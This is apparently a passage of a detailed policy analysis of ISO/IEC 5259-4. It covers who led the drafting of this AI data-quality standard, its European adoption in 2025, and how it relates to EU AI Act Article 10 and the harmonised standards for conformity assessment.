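A Chinese expert now convenes WG 2, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), which describes a meeting in Beijing in December 2025. But Boyd still held the post in November 2024, four months after Part 4 was published, so China's current position in the working group cannot explain how the standard came about.

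### Was the editor Chinese?

China very probably led the work on ISO/IEC 5259-4, but the evidence is indirect. The list of editors that SC 42 reappointed in October 2024 has no entry for Part 4, and a search found no other document that gives the editor's name.

The December 2025 SESEC report lists Part 4 among six published international standards whose development Chinese experts led. SESEC does not explain what "led" means, but SC 42's records list the editors of three of the other five standards (on the controllability of AI systems, knowledge engineering, and computational approaches to AI), and all three editors are Chinese. If SESEC used the word consistently, Part 4 also had a Chinese editor.

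The editor of ISO/IEC 5259-4 may have had a co-editor from another country. One unfinished project that SESEC counts as Chinese-led is a standard on measuring the performance of AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) supported two co-editors for it, Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States, so it could be called American-led with about as much justification.

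The list in SESEC's account may well have come from CESI, because SESEC was reporting on a meeting at which Fan Kefeng and a colleague from CESI presented the year's work. SESEC is a European observer, so its account is still more useful than another Chinese press release.

### South Korea's claim

Like China, South Korea announced a success in July 2024. Its science ministry did so on 18 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Standard on Data Quality for Data Analysis and Machine Learning*. That was three days after Part 4 was published and a month before iFLYTEK's statement.

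ETRI, a research institute for electronics and telecommunications, gives the fullest South Korean account. It first says that Korean researchers created an international standard for evaluating and managing the quality of AI data, and names ETRI's Ha Suwook as the project leader. It later specifies that the team led the development of Part 1, the overview and terminology, and a note under a manager's quotation explains that "this standard" refers to ISO/IEC 5259-1. *Korea Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Reliability* (2024), a summary of the ministry's announcement by the consultancy GCA, also links the approval to Part 1.

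The narrower South Korean claim is compatible with China's, since the two countries led different parts. ETRI also called its standard, Part 1, the world's first official one to support AI safety and reliability through data quality. ISO/IEC (2024) published Part 1 on 2 July, thirteen days before the Chinese-led Part 4, but published Part 3 on 2 July as well. iFLYTEK claimed only that Part 4 was the first such standard led by China, which is harder to dispute.

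It is less clear who started the series. Jo's *AI Data International Standards, Led by Korea* reports on the April 2020 meeting from the South Korean government's side. It says South Korea was leading the data quality work by defining its concept and scope, and the United States and Germany planned to help with verification procedures and measurement. It does not mention China in connection with data quality. Moon's *Han Leads International Discussions on AI Data and Machine Learning Standards*, from November 2020, goes further and describes the whole subject as a South Korean proposal adopted in April.

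Neither report mentions that SC 42 had agreed to vote on three separate proposals. Most likely, South Korea submitted the overview, CESI and iFLYTEK submitted the process framework, and each side later described only its own proposal. South Korea may also have had the idea for a series first. It had led a special group on AI data since October 2019, and Jo's article shows it claiming the lead on data quality four months before the date iFLYTEK gives for the approval of Part 4. But SC 42 had assigned WG 2 to study the question that same October, so several countries probably had similar ideas.

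The leadership of the series as a whole is quite mixed:

| Part | Subject | Who led or edited it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview and terminology | Ha Suwook, South Korea |
| 2 | Measures | Kyoung-Sook Kim, Japan |
| 3 | Management requirements | No name found |
| 4 | Process framework | Chinese experts, after a proposal by CESI and iFLYTEK |
| 5 | Governance | Gyeung-Min Kim, South Korea |
| 6 | Visualisation | Stephen Kwan, United States |

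South Korea has the strongest claim to have led the ISO/IEC 5259 series, because it led two of the six parts. One of these was Part 1, which Part 4 builds on.

### Did the national data standards committee write it?

In November 2026 the National Data Administration credited the standard to China's national committee for data standards, working under the agency's guidance, but this is very hard to accept given the dates.

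According to SESEC's *TC609 Advances China’s New National Data Standards*, the National Data Administration set up the committee, officially named SAC/TC609. The agency opened in October 2023, when the project was already more than three years old and only two months before the date on the cover of the final draft. The committee cannot have written the proposal or the early drafts, because its parent agency did not exist when they were written. The committee appears to have held its founding meeting in October 2024, three months after the standard was published.

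The mistake may be innocent. Countries that take part in international standards work have "mirror committees" at home, which nominate experts and prepare the national position. TC609, whose secretariat CESI hosts, now mirrors WG 2, the group that wrote Part 4. CESI also hosts the Chinese AI committee that mirrors SC 42 as a whole. Much the same people may have done the work under the AI committee's name and reported it under TC609's. If so, the agency probably credited TC609 with work it had inherited.

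### How much influence did leading the work bring?

The National Data Administration also said in November that Chinese experts led the drafting. This is fair if it means that Chinese organisations started the work, that a Chinese expert probably led the writing, and that national bodies from many countries then approved the result. It would be wrong to describe Part 4 as a Chinese standard that ISO and IEC approved as a formality.

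The votes do not show how much of the original Chinese draft survived. A country may approve a text because its experts rewrote the parts they disliked, or because nobody there read it closely. Telling which happened would require the first working draft and the comments on it, which ISO and IEC do not publish.

In some groups the editor may meet little resistance. Filip reported that a project on the robustness of neural networks had cancelled two meetings because experts had sent in no contributions. If Part 4 also drew few contributions, the people who proposed it could have written most of it themselves. But it probably attracted more interest than a method for testing neural networks, because data labelling was already a large industry with customers in many countries.

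A country's experts share a single vote in a ballot, but each can join a working group, submit text and argue for it, so having more experts helps during drafting. By July 2025 China had 106 experts registered in SC 42, including 23 whom the Chinese AI committee had recruited during 2024. These figures postdate the drafting of Part 4 and cover all of SC 42, so they are weak evidence of who helped draft this standard.

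Chinese leadership of the working group on data (WG 2) may matter more for the next edition of Part 4. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so Part 4 is due for review by 2029, and any revision would normally go back to WG 2. In July 2025 the international group of China's AI committee listed leadership in data standards among its aims, and by December a Chinese expert was convening WG 2. Convenors serve three-year terms, so someone else may hold the post by 2029.

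## What did European bodies adopt, and when?

CEN approved the text of ISO/IEC 5259-4, unchanged, as the European Standard EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 on 18 May 2025. Fan Kefeng gave neither the number nor the date in his remarks, but this is almost certainly the adoption he meant, and he announced it 18 months after the approval.

The main evidence is the standard's title page and European foreword, available through iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. The earlier dates come from *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* on Genorma, a site that tracks draft standards, and from national notices by DIN in Germany and LSD in Lithuania (*prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*, 2025).

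| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2024 | ISO and IEC publish the international standard |
| 23 November 2024 | The European draft enters the enquiry stage |
| 31 January 2025 | The German and Lithuanian bodies open the draft to public comment |
| 31 March 2025 | German comment period ends |
| 3 April 2025 | Lithuanian comment period ends |
| 18 May 2025 | CEN approves the European Standard |
| 21 May 2025 | CEN makes the final text available to its members |
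| November 2025 | Deadline for national adoption and for withdrawing conflicting national standards |
| 24 November 2026 | Fan announces the adoption in Beijing |

Some pages give a different date for the European adoption. Nemko Digital, which advises companies on AI rules, puts it in February 2025. That cannot be right, because the draft was still open for comment in Germany and Lithuania that month. Perhaps somebody mistook the release of the draft for the adoption.

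### Approval without a second vote

A European Standard normally goes through two votes. The first is the enquiry, a 12-week period in which national bodies collect comments from the public, submit them and vote on the draft. The second is an eight-week formal vote on the final text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the technical committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes.

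JTC 21, the joint AI committee, almost certainly skipped it for Part 4. Lithuania was collecting comments until 3 April, and a formal vote that opened the next day would have lasted until the end of May, well after CEN's approval. (These rules are from the January 2026 edition, and an earlier edition applied to this vote. But the 2026 edition opens with a list of its main changes, and neither the enquiry nor the formal vote is on it.)

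So no technical objection from any country changed the text, and there may not have been many. The Lithuanian notice records zero comments, but this is weak evidence because Lithuania is a small country and other bodies may have submitted comments that JTC 21 rejected. Still, the process looks more like routine adoption than a close examination of the standard.

### How CEN takes over an international text

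CEN and ISO have cooperated under the Vienna Agreement since 1991. CENELEC and IEC have a similar arrangement, which began that year as the Lugano Agreement and is now called the Frankfurt Agreement. CEN-CENELEC says that one of the main objectives of these agreements is to prevent duplicate work. A joint committee such as JTC 21 sends each draft to one of its two parent organisations for voting. Part 4 went to CEN, so the Vienna Agreement presumably applies.

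An international standard can become a European one in two ways. If the work is still under way, the international and European organisations can approve the same draft in parallel. If ISO and IEC have already published the standard, the European side decides whether it is acceptable, either as it stands or with modifications. Part 4 took the second route, so JTC 21 had no part in drafting it, although some of CEN's members, including the British body, also vote in SC 42.

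CEN-CENELEC's rules favour adopting an existing standard over writing a new one. *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024) lists the adoption of ISO standards among CEN's aims and reserves "homegrown" European Standards for cases where the needs of the European market justify them. JTC 21 would have needed a reason to write its own data quality process, but hardly needed one to accept a process that already existed and that many of the same countries had probably voted for a year earlier. The adoption shows that European standards bodies found Part 4 acceptable, but not that they compared it with alternatives and judged it the best.

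### The vote

Each country has one vote in CEN, and a European Standard has to pass two tests. Let Y and N be the numbers of countries voting for and against, and P with the matching subscript their combined populations:

$$\frac{Y}{Y+N} \ge 0.55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P_Y}{P_Y+P_N} \ge 0.65$$

Abstentions do not count. If all 34 countries vote, at least 19 must be in favour, and those in favour must have nearly two-thirds of the total population.

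If a draft fails, CEN counts again using only the votes of members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. (Liechtenstein has no member in CEN.) For example, if Germany, France and Türkiye voted against a draft and all other members voted for it, the countries in favour would have about 62% of the population and the draft would fail. In the second count, which excludes Türkiye, the share in favour would rise to about 67% and the draft would pass. Votes from outside the EEA therefore count, but they cannot block a standard that enough EEA countries want.

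A standard that passes on the second count carries a narrower obligation, binding the EEA members but other members only if they voted in favour. The foreword to Part 4 lists all 34 countries as bound, which suggests that the standard passed on the first count. But that list may be standard wording, and a search found no published result of the vote.

CEN counts votes differently when the European Commission has requested a standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the organisations changed their rules to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. For requested work, they now always count the EEA members separately, rather than only after a failed vote. Part 4 probably went through the ordinary procedure, since the catalogue of the Estonian national standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" under related EU directives or regulations.

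### Whom the duty to adopt binds

CEN's members normally have six months to turn a European Standard into a national one. A member can publish the identical text under its own cover or endorse the standard by issuing a notice. The notice can be a single page giving the standard's number, its title, the date from which it is valid and where to get it.

Members may translate the text but not alter its content or restrict its use. They must also withdraw any conflicting national standard. While a European Standard is being prepared, they may not publish a new national standard that departs from it, a rule CEN and CENELEC call "standstill". This is why they can advertise in *European Standardization* that one European Standard replaces 34 national ones.

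At least five countries adopted the standard before the November 2025 deadline. Estonia's edition became valid on 2 June 2025. The British edition followed a week later, according to a shop listing, en-standard.eu's *BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025* (2025). Slovenia's is dated July, and DIN dates the German edition September. The same shop's listing for the Czech edition, en-standard.eu's *CSN EN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), gives 1 October. The other 29 countries also had to adopt the standard, and most probably have, since adopting European Standards is a condition of membership.

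None of this binds a company. If DIN had already had a data labelling standard that contradicted clause 8 of Part 4, it would have had to withdraw that standard by November 2025. But a German firm that labels CVs could have kept using the withdrawn method, or used no written method at all, without breaking any CEN rule. A customer could require Part 4 in a contract, but it could have done that with the international version too.

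These rules do not bind regulators either. CEN's decisions bind its members only within their legal powers as national standards bodies, which usually do not include telling a ministry, a court or a market surveillance authority how to assess an AI system. The adoption in May 2025 changed the catalogues of 34 standards bodies, and any further effect would need a separate legal or commercial step.

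### The 34 countries

The membership of CEN extends well beyond the EU:

- the 27 EU member states
- Iceland and Norway, which belong to the EEA but not the EU
- Switzerland, which belongs to neither
- North Macedonia, Serbia and Türkiye, which are candidates to join the EU
- the United Kingdom, which left it

CEN has a membership category for countries that have an agreement with the EU and rules compatible with the main regulations of the EU single market. Of the 34 members, only the United Kingdom has to rely on this category.

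The National Data Administration's figure of "more than 30 European countries", reported by 第一财经, is accurate as a count of standards bodies, and Albania's standards body may by now have joined them. Albania is an affiliate of CEN, a status for countries preparing to join the EU, and affiliates must adopt the standards of any committee they take part in. On 7 January 2026, the Albanian body, DPS, opened a project to adopt the European version, according to its *prSSH EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025*.

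Saying that "the EU" adopted the standard is less precise, because seven of the countries are outside the Union. The phrase has some basis, since the EU officially recognises CEN as one of three organisations responsible for European standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *About CEN*. European institutions also attend CEN's General Assembly, but only as observers without a vote.

### The rest of the series, and the rest of the world

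JTC 21 evidently handled Part 4 together with Parts 1, 2 and 3 of the series. A list of publications for May 2025 from CENELEC (2025), posted by Moldova's standards body, shows the four parts one after another, each as a new European Standard.

The European decision covered a series to which several countries had contributed, so it is hard to read as an endorsement of Chinese leadership in particular. South Korea could announce, as truthfully as China did, that Europe had adopted its standard on AI data quality, and Japan could do the same for the measures in Part 2.

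The package does not include Part 5, on governance. ISO/IEC published it only in February 2025, when the enquiry on Part 4 was already under way. As of March 2026, the German catalogue still listed it only as an international standard, with no European committee responsible, and a search found no sign that CEN had adopted it since.

Australia and Canada also adopted Part 4 before Europe did. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 5259.4:2024* (2024) is an identical national edition dated 13 September 2024, two months after the international one and eight months before CEN's approval. Canada's edition, which appears in the German catalogue as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), dates from March 2025. Standards bodies routinely adopt ISO texts this way, but the European adoption was larger in scale because a single vote obliged 34 countries to follow.

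CEN relies on ISO and IEC to periodically review the standards it has adopted from them, rather than running its own reviews. If their review of ISO/IEC 5259-4, due by 2029, leads to a revision, CEN will have to decide whether to adopt the new edition.

### Why announce it 18 months later?

A news search found no further step by European bodies in autumn 2026, only Chinese reports of the announcement. The search did not cover European sources thoroughly, so it could have missed a minor decision, such as one by a national authority. A further step would help explain the timing, and Fan's claim about compliance assessment might then rest on something more recent than CEN's approval.

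There is no better explanation in the catalogues. DIN's September 2025 edition was still current in August 2026, so there was no new German version to announce by then. The Albanian project began in January 2026, but calling that adoption by the EU would be odd.

The occasion is probably enough to explain why SAMR mentioned an achievement from the previous year. The press conference was about helping Chinese AI companies abroad, so SAMR needed examples of Chinese standards work that foreigners had accepted. CCTV's report includes the European adoption in a survey of international cooperation, alongside regular contacts with AI standards committees in Southeast Asia and Russia and joint projects with Laos and Cambodia. It is normal for such a survey to include achievements from the previous year.

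## What does EU law require of training data, and which standards count as proof?

Article 10 of the AI Act sets the EU's requirements for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. A company may meet them in any way it chooses, but the easiest way to prove compliance is to follow a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal. The Commission has almost certainly not cited EN ISO/IEC 5259-4, and no cited standard seems to cover Article 10 yet. CEN and CENELEC are writing one for Article 10, prEN 18284, which was still unfinished in July 2026.

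### What Article 10 requires

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 10 in July 2026 but left its main requirements unchanged. Davenport (2025), who convenes the JTC 21 working group drafting the dataset standard, goes through those requirements paragraph by paragraph in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

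Under paragraph 1, if a high-risk system uses a model trained on data, its training, validation and testing datasets must all meet the criteria in the rest of the article. A model learns from the training data, its developers use the validation data to compare versions and adjust settings, and they keep the testing data aside for a final check. Hiring is a high-risk use, so all three datasets would have to meet the criteria at the firm with the 10,000 CVs.

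Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's intended purpose. It lists eight subjects for them, which the CV firm might deal with as follows:

| Point | Subject | What the CV firm might record |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Why it trains on whole CVs instead of a form with fixed fields |
| (b) | Collection and origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose | Applicants sent the CVs to get a job, not to train a model |
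| (c) | Preparation, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation | Who labelled the CVs, and with what instructions |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | "Invite" records a recruiter's opinion, not how well the person would do the job |
| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability of the data | Whether there are enough CVs from nurses |
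| (f) | Possible biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination | Whether labellers rejected older applicants without good reason |
| (g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | A separate check of the labels for older applicants |
| (h) | Gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them | Hardly any CVs from people returning after a long illness, and a plan to find more |

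Point (f) emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If the CV firm trained next year's model on the careers of people this year's model invited, the new data would not include the applicants who were wrongly rejected, so nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

A firm could deal with all eight points and still have poor data, so paragraph 3 sets requirements for the data themselves. They must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A few wrong labels therefore don't automatically break the law, but a provider cannot excuse irrelevant data by saying that it had nothing better.

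The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people the provider intends the system to be used on. In the earlier example, all the wrong labels concerned the 500 applicants over 55. The firm could perhaps defend the overall error rate of 1.5%, but it would have much more trouble defending the 30% rate for older applicants.

The same group may also be too small. If one in five of the people who will apply through the system are over 55, the firm's data, where the share is one in twenty, look unrepresentative. Paragraph 3 allows a provider to meet the criteria with a combination of datasets, so the firm could add a second set. To bring the share up to 20% using only CVs from older applicants, it would need x more of them, where

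$$\frac{500 + x}{10{,}000 + x} = 0.2$$

which gives x = 1,875. The Act does not require a share of 20%, or any other number. "Sufficiently representative" leaves the provider to decide what is enough and an authority to disagree later.

Paragraph 4 requires datasets to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. For example, German CVs often describe apprenticeships that have no close equivalent elsewhere, and a model trained without examples of these may rank good candidates low. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to meet paragraph 4, even if the provider applies no standard. A Chinese company that had trained its model only on CVs from Shenzhen would not get this presumption in Germany, however carefully it had labelled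 them.

Paragraph 6 covers high-risk systems that do not involve training a model, such as a program that applies rules written by hand. For these, the data requirements apply only to the testing data.

### Sensitive data

Paragraph 5, now removed, allowed providers to process special categories of personal data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. EU data protection law otherwise heavily restricts the use of such data. The 2026 regulation moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

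Article 4a sets strict conditions for using special-category data. The provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It has to control access to the special-category data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Age is not a special category, so the CV firm could check its labels for older applicants without using Article 4a. It would need the article to check whether labellers had treated applicants with disabilities differently.

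Paragraph 1 counts these conditions among the quality criteria for datasets, as the old version did, but in June 2025 JTC 21 was not writing a standard for them. Davenport said this was because the provision was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee had no earlier work to build on and lacked specific expertise. He asked how anybody could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

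### How a standard gets its legal weight

EU product laws have worked in much the same way since 1985. The law contains essential requirements, which are fairly general, and standards supply the technical detail. Commission explanations published by the European Ombudsman describe most of the steps by which a standard acquires a legal effect:

1. Request. The Commission asks one or more of the recognised European standards organisations to write standards in support of a law.
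2. Drafting. Experts write the text, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
3. Review. The Commission assesses whether the standard does what the law needs. For the AI Act it also reads drafts before they go out for public enquiry.
4. Citation. If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.
5. Presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, a system that follows the cited standard counts as meeting the requirements that the standard covers.

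According to the European Commission's request, the presumption covers the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but only as far as the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers them. A standard on logging therefore gives no presumption about training data. Authorities can still act if they find that a system does not in fact comply. The main benefit to a company is that it does not have to persuade anyone that its method was suitable.

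Without a cited standard, the company has to explain in its technical documentation how its approach meets the law. It can use an international standard, a method from a research paper or one it developed itself. When suitable harmonised standards are missing, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41, and following these also gives a presumption of conformity.

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. In late 2025 the Commission was pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. By July 2026 JTC 21 had finished one of the main ones. The table matches the standards listed by Luxembourg's standards body in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) with the articles they are meant to support.

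| Subject | Article | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Data | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Under development in July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229, in three parts | Under development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Under development in July 2026 |
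| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in October 2026 |

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that the provider of a high-risk AI system needs: who is responsible for what, how the provider controls the system's life cycle, and what it documents. It met much more resistance in Europe than EN ISO/IEC 5259-4. The public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft fell short on both the share of countries in favour and the share of population they represent. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with a JTC 21 task group, reports 1,288 comments. The working group planned a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones.

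The repairs evidently worked, since the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 treats data as one of many things for the provider to manage. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and otherwise handling data, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions data quality among the subjects the standard addresses. A firm might use the standard to decide who approves a dataset. But whether 500 CVs from older applicants are enough falls under Article 10, which a presumption about quality management does not cover.

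Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but quality management (Article 17) is in Section 3. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* still presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17. The sentence that the EU added to Article 40 in 2026 also refers to a presumption for both sections. The legislators probably assumed that the presumption already covered Section 3, since they did not change the main provision.

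### Is EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 cited?

Implementing Decision 2026/2274 is the most obvious place for the Commission to cite the data quality standard of May 2025, but there is strong evidence that it does not. Digital Policy Alert connects the decision only with EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC call EN 18286 the first harmonised European standard for the AI Act, which would be wrong if the Commission had already accepted the data quality standard. The decision's title refers to "harmonised standards" for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission commonly uses the plural in such titles and adds later standards by amending the decision.

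The iTeh Standards entry for EN 18286 lists the AI Act as the related EU law and cites two Commission requests, M/593 and M/613. The Estonian catalogue's entry for EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 has "None" in the corresponding field. A harmonised standard must be based on a Commission request, so the Commission cannot simply list a European Standard in the Official Journal afterwards if CEN adopted it without one.

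A company that follows EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 therefore gets no presumption of conformity with Article 10. No other data standard currently provides one either.

### The dataset standard

JTC 21 started work on prEN 18284, "Quality and governance of datasets in AI", on 5 September 2024, according to DIN. ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 5259-4 less than two months earlier. The committee adopted that standard in May 2025 but kept writing prEN 18284, so it evidently did not regard ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a replacement.

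According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard will provide requirements and guidance for creating and managing training, validation and testing datasets for any AI technology. It will also define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These nearly match the four criteria in Article 10(3), which uses "free of errors" instead of "correctness".

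A draft from June 2025 gives a better idea of the contents. Davenport lists its main clauses:

- Clause 6, on dataset governance, corresponds to paragraph 2 of Article 10. It includes planning and the connection with the provider's quality management system.
- Clause 7 deals with raw data. One part concerns poisoned data, which somebody has tampered with to make the model misbehave, and another concerns removing bias.
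- Clause 8 covers annotations, again with parts on poisoning and bias. In the CV example, this would apply to the labels.
- Clause 9 is about releasing a dataset, and clause 10 about maintaining and retiring it.
- Clause 11 covers the use of datasets in AI, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data.

The last of these probably concerns near-duplicates split between the training and testing data, a common cause of inflated test results. For example, an applicant might have sent the CV firm two versions of the same CV, a year apart. If one is in the training data and the other in the testing data, the model is tested on almost the same content it was trained on, so it scores better than it should. A check for exact duplicates would miss this because the two files are different.

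The June 2025 list may not match the final table of contents, because Davenport was still asking for more contributions, particularly on governance and the data life cycle. In early January 2026, the working group reviewed the dataset standard and the separate bias standard over three days in Delft. In February, ETUC reported further adjustments and a target of 15 June for sending both standards to the Commission, before any public enquiry. Portail Qualité's July list still shows both as under development.

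The bias standard, prEN 18283, covers bias that the provider or user of a system did not intend. It applies to more than data, because the choice of algorithm can also bias a model. The 2025 draft separates reducing bias from reducing its impact. For example, the CV firm could reduce bias by correcting the labels of older applicants, or it could leave the data unchanged and reduce the impact by having a recruiter review every older applicant the model rejects. Davenport wanted help with measures of bias, among other subjects, which is understandable because people have proposed many definitions of fairness and some of them conflict.

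### Why not use the ISO and IEC standards?

The closest comparison is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It was already on sale when JTC 21 began work on EN 18286, and companies can get certified to it. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC circulated it for adoption as a European Standard. But ETUC notes that there are no plans to harmonise it under the AI Act, because EN 18286 is the candidate to cover the Act's requirements, particularly those on health, safety and fundamental rights.

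ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives and the risks it has identified, while the EU AI Act protects people outside the organisation, who may have no say in those objectives. An organisation with an excellent management system can therefore still decide, after careful review, to accept a risk that the law does not allow it to impose on others.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series has a similar difficulty because it defines data quality by the organisation's own requirements, while Article 10 sets requirements that the organisation cannot lower. A presumption of conformity also depends on whether anyone can tell that an organisation has followed the standard, which is hard when the text mainly makes recommendations.

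JTC 21's official scope, as Portail Qualité reproduces it, includes considering international standards for adoption and producing standards to support EU legislation and European values. EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 belongs to the first task and prEN 18284 to the second.

The Commission also does not plan to cite ISO/IEC 42001, which comes from the same subcommittee, whose chair and secretariat are American, so the omission of ISO/IEC 5259-4 should not be read as a rejection of Chinese work. International origin does not in itself rule a standard out. The European and international committees have developed ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, in parallel under international leadership. ETUC expects that standard to support Article 12 of the Act at least in part if the Commission's assessment is positive. The 2025 draft of prEN 18284 also takes its terms for releasing datasets from ISO/IEC 12792,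 an international standard on transparency.

However, writing new standards has left companies waiting. They could buy ISO/IEC 5259-4, the international standard for data quality processes, in July 2024, but more than two years later they still have no European equivalent written for the Act. Some will have built their data processes around the ISO/IEC series and may have to revise them. The Commission could answer that quickly citing an unsuitable standard would have been worse, because it would have given companies a presumption of conformity for data that might not meet Article 10. That seems right for a text as general as Part 4, but it is a weaker defence of the time JTC 21 has taken since.

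### Who carries out the assessment?

Article 43 of the Act sets out two main procedures. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system complies. No outsider needs to see the data before the system goes on sale, although market surveillance authorities can demand access later.

The other procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess AI systems. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again, which would be expensive for a large model.

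The type of system determines which procedure applies:

- Most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, require only internal control. The CV firm would assess itself.
- Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body.
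- AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices or lifts, goes through the assessment that the product law prescribes. The assessor then checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time.

A cited standard would be a convenience for the CV firm, but a biometrics company may need one to avoid assessment by an outside body. While no cited standard covers Article 10, the company lacks part of what it needs to use internal control instead. Some product manufacturers face the same problem. Certain product laws let them avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but if the product contains high-risk AI, those standards or common specifications must also cover all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 cannot meet this need in either case because it is neither a cited standard nor a common specification.

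The 2026 regulation clarified that adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside body. If a system is both part of a regulated product and on the Annex III list, the procedure in the product law applies. The Commission must also request further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product laws together.

The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems, including some built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Commission will entrust the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf.

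AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a non-binding guide to conformity assessment to help companies until the full set of harmonised standards is ready. It recommends two general international standards on conformity assessment, ISO/IEC 17000 and ISO/IEC 17007, as "relevant technical references", almost exactly the phrase Fan Kefeng used in Beijing. A European authority can evidently describe an international standard this way without suggesting that it gives a presumption of conformity.

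### The new deadlines

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union postponed them because standards, other guidance and national authorities were all late. They will now apply to Annex III uses, including the CV firm's, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

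Machinery is now an exception, because the EU moved it to the group of products whose own laws will incorporate the AI requirements. The Commission must make sure the corresponding machinery rules apply by 2 August 2028.

Older systems also get a grace period. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Some companies may therefore hurry to release a first version. But AI products change often, and a provider that redesigns its model in 2028 would have to comply in full.

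EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, prEN 18284, the dataset standard, would need to start its 12-week enquiry by about the end of December 2026 for a citation to take effect by 2 December 2027. If the enquiry starts later, or if the Commission asks for substantial changes, hiring tools and other Annex III systems could come under Article 10 before a harmonised standard for that article exists.

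## Can a company use this standard in an EU conformity assessment?

A company can use EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 in an EU conformity assessment as evidence of how it managed its data, but following the standard does not prove that the data meet Article 10 of the AI Act. The standard is a good guide to preparing and labelling data. It helps much less with bias, the groups of people a system affects, and the place where people will use the system.

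Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider that has not applied cited harmonised standards must list in its technical documentation any other relevant standards it applied. EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 could go on that list. An assessor would then know which method the provider had followed, but would still have to decide whether the method was good enough.

### Article 10 compared with Part 4

The table below matches each duty with the closest clause of Part 4, using the sample on the iTeh Standards website. "Full" means the clause covers the same subject, "partial" means it leaves out some of the subject or the legal test, and "absent" means no public wording or heading deals with the duty. Only the headings of Clauses 7 to 12 are public, so a few ratings may be too low or too high.

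| Duty in the AI Act | Closest clause of Part 4 | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) Design choices | 7.2 requirements, 7.3 planning | Partial | Covers choices about data, but has no heading for the reasons behind them |
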